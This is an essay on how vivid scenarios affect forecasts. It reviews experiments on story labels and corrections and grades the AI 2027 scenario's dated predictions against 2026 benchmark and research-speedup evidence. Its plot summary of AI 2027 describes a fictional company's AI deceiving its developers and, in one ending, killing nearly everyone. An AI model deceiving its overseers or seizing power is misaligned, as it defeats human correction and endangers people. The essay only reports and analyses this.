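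The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized the question's wording and presentation, and titotal explained the mistake in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

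The two meanings can differ greatly. Every expert could be certain that AI will develop at a moderate pace and that 23% of panelists will still call it rapid because a few details match. They would all answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Experts could also answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist would call it rapid.

A commenter on titotal's post raises a separate concern that choosing among the options could pull panelists' forecasts upward if even the baseline scenario assumes more progress than they would have predicted unprompted. To measure this effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios or none. One advantage of asking for the closest match is that panelists don't have to believe every detail of a scenario will come true.

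Researchers can also ask what would follow if a written scenario happened. Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The economists expected that share to fall by 2050 to 59.2% with slow progress in AI, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

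The typical economist, told to assume the rapid scenario, expected labor force participation to be only about four points lower than under the slow one. Like Noah Smith in his reply to Citrini, these economists could accept a dramatic scenario for the technology without expecting equally dramatic effects on the economy. Their forecasts for rapid progress ranged from 45.5% to 61.0%, so they were far from unanimous or certain. The participation rate would also not capture some of the damage described in Citrini's memo, because people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work still count as participating.

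METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller pilot with a similar design, in which 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical AI developments. Neither study compared a vivid description with a plain one, so they show how experts reason from a scenario but not whether its style affects them.

### Forecasts before and after a famous scenario

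No published study appears to have isolated the effect of AI 2027 or the Citrini memo on experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began in the summer of 2025, a few months after AI 2027 came out, so it has no answers from before that scenario. But it did ask the same question before and after Citrini posted the memo in February 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026.

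Experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

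These changes are small, and AI improved during those nine months. In an earlier survey on AI research, the median expert expected the best models to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on a recent version of the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People who had underestimated AI this much had good reason to raise their forecasts, whether or not they had read Citrini's memo. If the memo had been the main cause, one might also expect the public to have moved at least as much as the superforecasters, although fewer members of the public may have read it.

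The survey of economists ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, so its last week overlaps with the excitement over the memo. Comparing answers from that week with earlier ones would be a poor test of the memo's effect, since people who respond late may differ from those who respond early. A better test would be to ask the same forecasters the same question on several dates shortly before and after a scenario came out. It would also need to allow for the usual movement of forecasts, since those on Metaculus often shift around the release of a new model.

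Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and two widely publicized open letters warned about AI's dangers. The year by which researchers expected an even chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and their answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Researchers seem to have responded to the new models without becoming more pessimistic because of the warnings, though good news about regulation may have offset the warnings' effect.

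The 13-year shift during that eventful year was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats for asking about timing, but this doesn't mean that experts resist stories. A researcher who has never estimated when machines will do every occupation has to come up with a date on the spot, and the question influences what comes to mind. Someone who has debated extinction for years already has an answer and can defend it. Yet Tetlock's specialists knew their subject well and were still the most affected when they wrote the stories themselves. Experts may therefore be swayed more by scenarios they develop in detail than by ones they read. Testing that would require a large trial with a long AI scenario and a same-content control.

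## AI 2027 as a scenario and as a forecast

Tetlock's experts overrated futures they had written out themselves. The five people who wrote AI 2027 also wrote out a future in detail, then scrapped it and started again. Unlike Citrini, they called their scenario a best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also gave dates, and as of December 2026 enough of those dates have passed to check the scenario against events.

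### The story and the research behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month. In mid-2025 companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito. The agents bungle many tasks and few people rely on them, but coding agents are already changing programmers' work. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centers in the world, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

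OpenBrain then uses its models to speed up its own research. China steals one of the models in early 2027. During that year, OpenBrain's systems go from automating all of its programming to outperforming its human researchers. The story splits in October 2027, when signs emerge that the most advanced system is deceiving the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company first pauses to build a system that people can control. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the other because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

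Research pages support the story, including a mathematical model of when AI will be able to do all of a company's programming. The group also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

Readers had some reason to trust AI 2027 because of who wrote it. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program run by the research organization RAND. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a rougher scenario that correctly predicted limits on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote AI 2027 in a livelier style, lists some of the 2021 scenario's mistakes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. For example, the export limits came in 2022, not 2024 as predicted,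 and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted. But one good forecast is a short track record, and few people would have looked up the 2021 blog post if it had turned out badly.

### How likely was 2027?

The research pages give probabilities for when AI will pass certain milestones, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put no probability on the story as a whole. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, they explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

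The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the median is 2029.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, it no longer matched anyone's median. Alexander hinted at this in the subtitle of his launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Readers who went straight to the scenario saw a year in the title and a confident narrative.

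Newspapers simplified the forecast further. Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo for the *New York Times*, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The following winter, several news articles discussed the group's later timelines, and the group had to correct the record again. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents the changes as gradual. Part of the confusion came from the group's own website, which displayed a forecast with Lifland's settings by default. His dates were later than Kokotajlo's, so anyone who compared them with the year in the scenario's title would have seen a much bigger shift than either man had made. The site now shows Kokotajlo's settings first.

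### The case for writing it all out

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so nobody can tell afterward who was right. They wanted critics to say which step in the scenario they rejected, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also argue that writing out the whole course of events exposes questions and connections a forecaster would otherwise miss. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script.

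The group has since applied the same idea to policy, calling it "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favors a policy writes out in detail what happens after a government adopts it, including how rivals respond and who has an incentive to cheat. Having to describe what happens in the third month, for example, may expose problems in a plan that sounds sensible in a paragraph. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) did this for their own preferred plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They call it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction".

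These are good reasons to write a scenario, but the writer gets most of the benefit. Working through OpenBrain's choices may reveal a gap in the writer's thinking, but readers see the scenario only after such gaps have been filled. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that writing a scenario can make writers realize a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. Tetlock's experts also revised their estimates after working through scenarios, and the revisions inflated their probabilities.

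### Criticism of the model and of the story

The physicist and blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model in June 2025. The model relied on measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In one version of the model, to which the group gave substantial weight, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, even an endless series of doublings takes a limited time:

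D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling takes four months, the model predicts that AI could complete tasks of any length after 40 months. The starting length doesn't appear in the formula, so the model would give nearly the same date even if present-day AI could manage only tasks a thousand times shorter, which titotal considered absurd. He also argued that the past data were too sparse to favor this curve over many others.

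Lifland corrected some errors that titotal had found but defended the idea of accelerating growth in time horizons, arguing that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is unclear what time horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate programming, and people strongly disagree about whether growth should accelerate. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

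The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that AI 2027 was vividly written but lacked the probabilities a forecast needs. Its research pages partly meet this objection by giving probabilities for the timing of milestones. They don't give probabilities for China stealing a model, OpenBrain's AI deceiving the company, or the company pressing on anyway. Under the conjunction rule, the complete story can be no more likely than its least likely step. Lifland accepts this, and told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely.

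Other readers found the story too smooth, because no war, recession or failed training run delays OpenBrain's models. Adding any particular mishap would have made the story even less probable, but some mishap is quite likely, and most mishaps cause delay. This is one reason the median year can be later than the most likely one, and a reader who takes the story's pace as typical will tend to expect its events too soon.

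If the model's dates were wrong, they would mislead someone who saw them in a plain table just as much as someone who read the story about OpenBrain. The story's own effect would be any difference between those two readers' beliefs, which nobody has measured. Correcting the model also doesn't refute the story's dates, because those were close to what Kokotajlo already believed. Marcus's complaint comes closest to describing an effect of the story. When a writer leaves out the probabilities, readers have to supply their own, and the experiments on detail suggest that they will often guess too high.

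### Timelines that moved later and then earlier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's measurable quantities had advanced overall at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the story was taking about 18 months. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them into categories, would have given an average of 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

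The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and a description such as "stumbling agents" is vague enough to grade generously. The measurable predictions, which the team published in a spreadsheet, are harder to fudge.

At 65% of the story's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff would push that period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, his median for fully automated programming was 2029 at the time, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

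The forecasts then moved back toward the scenario's dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

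They changed their minds mainly because of a new METR report on research at Anthropic. They concluded from it that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. If METR is right, that model underestimated the pace of progress, whereas critics had attacked the 2025 model it replaced for overestimating it.

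### The dated claims in December 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models, which include tasks that take people far longer than those in its earlier set. In METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

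The speed has surprised even people who follow these tests closely. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Extending the slower trend of 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20 hours. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

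AI 2027's curve was steeper. One reader noted in 2025 (*tdko's Shortform*) that it showed AI completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of that year. GPT-5, released in August, could complete 25-minute tasks at that success rate and tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The best model at the end of the year could complete tasks of about five hours at 50%. If its success rate fell with task length in the same proportion as GPT-5's, it could complete tasks of about 55 minutes at 80%.

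AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was about 64% when the scenario was published, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score in August was about 75%, so roughly half of the predicted gain had occurred.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares AI 2027's curve with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the curve is more than 110 times too high, and estimates derived from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times too high. AI 2027's curve is about three times as high as the METR-based estimates, or about six months ahead if time horizons double every four months. Most of the gap Naam found is therefore between tests and office work, with only a small part due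 to AI 2027's steeper curve. He also discusses objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

METR found that models were weak at tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for the rest of the scenario because an AI that replaces researchers has to choose which questions are worth studying.

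### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The central mechanism of AI 2027 is AI helping to build better AI. In the story, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without it, a modest effect that later becomes enormous.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is about what these estimates imply, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. They calculate that the AI 2027 scenario reaches that level five months later, so on this measure the world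 is ahead of the scenario.

Lorica adds that the twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The same calculation turns 1.4 into 1.3, which would shrink or erase the lead over the scenario. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

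Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to double for reasons plausibly due to AI. Cotra now works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR but later had doubts, because Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress by itself. He also distrusts staff reports that AI made them up to 12 times faster. At OpenAI, the median researcher would rather give up 40% of the team's staff than go back from the latest AI to an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies people work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, although he expects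 the true figure to be higher.

He also objects that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon outperform experts in every field. Progress in other fields may depend on data that companies can only collect slowly. The METR report is strong evidence for one step in AI 2027's scenario but provides little evidence about the later ones.

The two ways of comparing real progress with AI 2027 now give dates almost a year apart. In November 2026, 19 months after publication, the world would have reached about June 2026 in the story if it had moved at 75% of the story's pace. Measured by the research speedup, it had reached April 2027. The pace may have picked up since July, but anyone who says that reality is "ahead of" or "behind" AI 2027 has to specify which measure they are using.

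| Claim in AI 2027 | Position in December 2026 | Already a common expectation? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer agents stumble in mid-2025 while coding agents improve | Broadly right | Yes; both kinds of agent already existed |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Wrong; about 75% in August 2025 | No; faster than most expected |
| Four-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2025 | Wrong, probably by a factor of about four | No; well above the trend |
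| AI noticeably speeds up AI research during 2026 | Right in direction; size disputed | Partly; AI companies were aiming for it |
| One company leads by three to nine months | Unclear; Google's public models have caught up, but internal ones may not have | Partly |
| Automated programming, then superintelligence, during 2027 | Not yet due | Partly; Anthropic gave a similar date for powerful AI |

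The forecast in the last row is less distinctive than the scenario's fame suggests. A month before AI 2027 came out, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* notes. AI 2027 added a detailed path from research automation to superintelligence, and most of the steps on that path are set in the year ahead.

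### Readers and believers

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended it while adding that "nobody has a crystal ball". Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, and also worried that China might not pause AI development if the United States did.

That is good evidence of the scenario's reach, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed what Vance believed. His answer on China was already a common view in Washington before he read it. Many of the million visitors probably came because they were already worried about AI, and no published survey asked them for a probability before and after reading.

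AI 2027 has had a more visible influence on how people describe later events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding as "several months ahead" of the AI 2027 timeline. A reader who remembers how the story ends may find that phrasing more alarming than a twofold speedup on benchmarks. Aina's model predicts this effect when people hear an interpretation before the data arrive, but nobody has tested whether it happened here.

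METR's report was mostly numbers and redactions, yet Tadepalli writes that some people said it made them feel physically ill. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how several well-known commentators moved their forecasts earlier within two weeks. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly. If he is right, they overreacted to a technical report with no characters or plot, though many of its readers already knew the story of OpenBrain.

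## How scenarios can be written and labelled

Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified the dates in AI 2027 seven months after publishing it. CitriniResearch put its warning in the first lines of its memo, where every reader of the full text would see it. Either step is useful only if readers give a text less weight once they know what kind of text it is. Psychologists have tested this by giving people the same story under different labels.

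### The same story as fact, fiction or dream

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The researchers told some students it came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, with 274 students, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The students then judged how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. Their answers were much the same whichever label they had seen.

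One possible reason is that readers didn't take in the label. About a third of the students in the dream experiment later got the story's status wrong, even though the experimenters had printed it on every page. So in another experiment, Green and Brock made readers confirm the label before they started a story about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it still made no difference. Readers' beliefs about loyalty and friendship moved about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with those of students who hadn't read the story.

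That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a novelist may know as much about loyalty as a reporter does. The murder story differs because it could affect beliefs about how dangerous a group of real people is. Among students who remembered its label, those who thought it was true were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients in two of the three experiments, by about 10 points out of 120. But including only students who remembered the label meant the groups were no longer random, and one of the two differences was not quite statistically significant.

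Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, added a harsher label and a control group. They gave 186 British adults either an unrelated story or a version of the mall murder story introduced as news, as fiction or as a fake that someone had passed off as true. On a seven-point scale of how dangerous they considered psychiatric patients, participants averaged 3.90 in the control group, 4.79 after the "news", 4.94 after the "fiction" and 4.46 after the "fake".

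An invented murder is no evidence about real patients, so people who read the story as fiction or as a fake changed their beliefs more than they should have. Labelling the story a fake reduced its effect by a little under half compared with labelling it fiction, though that fraction is rough because each group had only about 40 people. The difference between the "fake" and "news" labels was not statistically significant overall and appeared mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard.

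A fiction label may even make readers less critical. In *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (Chung, Garst and colleagues, 2006), 392 students read a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Those who thought it was real seemed to examine it more critically, but the speech was about equally persuasive under both labels.

### Warnings and corrections

Corrections have a similar weakness. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when they explained the thick smoke. They blamed the paint less often if the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

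Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang found in 2010 that warning people about this effect in advance also reduced it. Combining a specific warning with an alternative explanation worked better than either alone, but some of the influence remained. Musolff and colleagues' participants were also swayed by a story they knew in advance was about the wrong company.

These results suggest that Citrini's disclaimer, "a scenario, not a prediction", probably did little to limit the memo's influence. The label was also vague. In the preface, Citrini hopes readers will be "more prepared for potential left tail risks", investors' jargon for unlikely but very bad outcomes. That is the closest Citrini comes to giving a probability, and many readers won't have recognized it as one.

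The disclaimer also covers the whole memo, although parts of it are true. The narrator says that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and soon afterward that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduced discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Readers can check the first figure, which describes the present, but the second could be an economist's estimate or part of the plot. A reader who discounted the whole memo would miss real information, and one who discounted only the obvious fiction might accept an invented number.

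### The panic of 1938

On October 30, 1938, Orson Welles broadcast a radio play of *The War of the Worlds* in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Krugman compares the broadcast with the Citrini episode. Historians now think the panic he describes, in which thousands of Americans packed churches and fled their homes, is greatly exaggerated.

The usual figures for Orson Welles's 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds" come from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated in 1940 that six million people heard it and 1.2 million of them were frightened or disturbed. He relied on a poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast, when newspapers had already covered the supposed panic at length. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow point out that a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households during the broadcast, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles.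 They add that people can be disturbed without panicking, and that newspapers were happy to embarrass radio, which was taking their advertisers. A. Brad Schwartz, who read many of the letters listeners sent afterward, found that some had been truly frightened but very few had fled.

CBS announced that the program was a play at the beginning, around the middle and at the end. In a survey that Cantril cites, people who tuned in late were much more likely to mistake it for news. People can likewise miss a label at the top of a text if they first see the text as a screenshot or a quotation. The broadcast is a reasonable example of some people missing a label, though not of mass panic.

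### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have had a similar problem with a scenario that contains no characters or plot. In the late 2000s, researchers chose four greenhouse gas pathways so that different climate models could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square meter of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Its emissions were near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. The researchers said that the pathways were not forecasts.

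RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCP climate scenarios whose designers had assumed no climate policy, so it was the natural choice for comparing action with inaction. Its strong warming also made effects easier to detect in a noisy model. Many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which most people would take to mean the future we should expect.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020. They noted that RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and would lead to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They asked researchers to include more plausible pathways and to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it remained useful for studying the period to 2050.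 Both could be right, because a pathway can match past emissions and still be unlikely to hold through 2100.

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether to give climate scenarios probabilities at all. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that readers would assign their own, knowing less than the experts did. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that emissions depend on human choices, and that probabilities for those choices would look more scientific than they were.

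Schneider's worry was justified. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely to calculate a probability range for future warming. The later labelling of RCP8.5 as "business as usual" also supports him, since that label is in effect a claim about probability. But Grübler and Nakicenovic had a point about scenarios that governments use to choose between policies. A government can't use a probability that already includes its own response to judge what would happen if it did nothing. A writer can deal with this by stating the condition, such as "10% if Congress passes no new law".

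### An invented recession every year

The Federal Reserve publishes an invented recession every year to test whether large banks could survive it. In the 2025 version, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by about a third. The Fed described it as hypothetical and not a forecast. Citrini's scenario was blamed for a sell-off and the Fed's was not, although Citrini's had almost the same label and a similar unemployment rate of 10.2%.

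Something other than the wording of the label must explain the difference. Investors expect the Fed's scenario, know what it is for, and can compare it with earlier ones. The Fed also publishes a baseline, with figures for the same economic variables in an ordinary year. It explains little about how the recession would start, so the scenario gives investors few new arguments. The comparison suggests that familiarity and format matter more than a disclaimer, but it can't separate their effects from those of the content.

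### Giving probabilities to decision makers

If readers invent their own probabilities, writers could state theirs. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an attempt to do this for senior officials. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted to know what would happen if American-led peace talks with Egypt failed. The researchers interviewed 19 intelligence analysts, academics and officials, usually for about three hours each. These experts estimated the probability of 22 events, such as a war with Syria or an oil boycott, if the talks succeeded and if they failed in various ways. The final report had fewer than 2,000 words.

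Neither Allon nor his ministry's director-general took much interest in the numbers. When the director-general was told that failure would raise the probability of war with Syria by 10 percentage points, he replied, "That is a small difference," though an extra one-in-ten chance of a full-scale war is not small. But Allon found the report unusually helpful because a few arguments and judgments had surprised him and made him think harder.

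Some of this indifference to the numbers was justified. When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they noticed that the experts thought failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, even though a war would have put those regimes at greater risk. The experts had been asked how probable each event was if the talks failed, but had apparently considered only whether the failure would cause it directly. Someone writing an AI scenario could easily make the same mistake, for example by estimating the effect of layoffs on house prices without considering the loan defaults that layoffs would cause.

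Numerical probabilities have done better than verbal ones in larger tests. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people and rounded them to match the probability phrases that intelligence agencies use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the exact numbers contained information that rounding lost. With seven equal categories, 2% and 13% both fall into the lowest one, although their odds differ by a factor of about seven. The probabilities of many AI disaster scenarios are probably in that range.

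Readers can also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, according to Friedman and colleagues, American military chiefs put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought that meant the odds were good. David Budescu and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries about the phrases the IPCC uses for probabilities. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90%, but people generally took it to mean a lower probability. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

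Numerical probabilities preserve information and reduce misunderstanding, but they don't make a busy official care. The forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were about questions that had clear answers, often within months. Nobody has shown that a forecaster can tell a 2% chance of an AI-driven crash from a 4% one.

### The case for vivid writing

The director-general might have reacted differently if he had first read an account of what a war with Syria would be like. Vivid detail can legitimately convey how bad an outcome would be, which a probability can't. A decision depends on that severity as much as on the probability. The story of a product manager who ends up driving for Uber helps readers understand what 10.2% unemployment would mean for a well-paid household, but it shouldn't make them think that rate is more likely.

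Absorbing stories seem to affect both judgments. When Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle anything in the murder story that seemed false, the more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed about ten. Absorption may have made readers less critical, but noticing false passages may also have kept readers from becoming absorbed. Either way, the most absorbed readers are the least likely to catch an error, so the writer has to be more careful about the facts.

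### What writers can do

The best-supported practice is to put a probability beside the main outcome. The evidence comes from forecasters and readers of climate reports; no published trial has added a probability to a long AI scenario. Writers should give separate numbers for the broad outcome and for the particular route in the story, or readers may apply the larger number to the whole plot. Numbers placed next to the outcome, instead of in a preface, are also more likely to be included when someone quotes the passage.

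Good indirect evidence supports adding a contrasting scenario of equal detail, since people made less one-sided predictions after explaining a second believable outcome. The two scenarios have to differ on whatever is in doubt. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share the same events until October 2027, so they can't correct a reader's impression of how soon those events will happen. Readers may also assume that two scenarios without probabilities are equally likely.

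It seems sensible to mark which statements in a scenario are known and which are invented, but the marks have to be explicit. Andrea Eslick, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh printed some factual claims in a story in red so that readers would check them, but readers became more likely to repeat the false ones later. The red type drew attention to the claims without indicating which were wrong. A mark that means "invented" should avoid this problem, but this hasn't been tested.

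A list of what is new would help readers who can't tell new information from a new combination of old facts. Finance professionals also found this distinction difficult. Lanir and Kahneman designed their report on the same principle, because officials already know most of what they read and can easily overlook what is new. Allon's reaction is encouraging, but he was only one reader.

A review date can keep a scenario from being used after its assumptions are outdated, as RCP8.5 was, but it can't affect the first wave of readers. Lanir and Kahneman also think that repeated estimates can be informative even when each is badly calibrated, because an unexpected change is a sign that something has happened.

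Writers should disclose their financial positions, but disclosure doesn't reliably protect readers. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure still gives readers information they can check. Eleven days before its memo, Citrini predicted that investors would move money from software into makers of physical goods, and it recommended some of those makers. This doesn't show that Citrini had bet against the companies in the memo, but readers deciding how far to trust the memo would want to know about the recommendations.

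### A passage before and after

Here is an invented passage in the usual style:

> In March 2028, Carol Jensen, a retired bus driver, opened a letter from the fund that held her savings. Private lenders had put a fifth of their money into software companies, and Larkfield, whose payroll program half of Ohio used, had just missed a payment. The fund had frozen withdrawals. By June, most of its rivals had done the same.

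The rewrite follows all six practices. Its probabilities, like its financial disclosure, are made up for the example.

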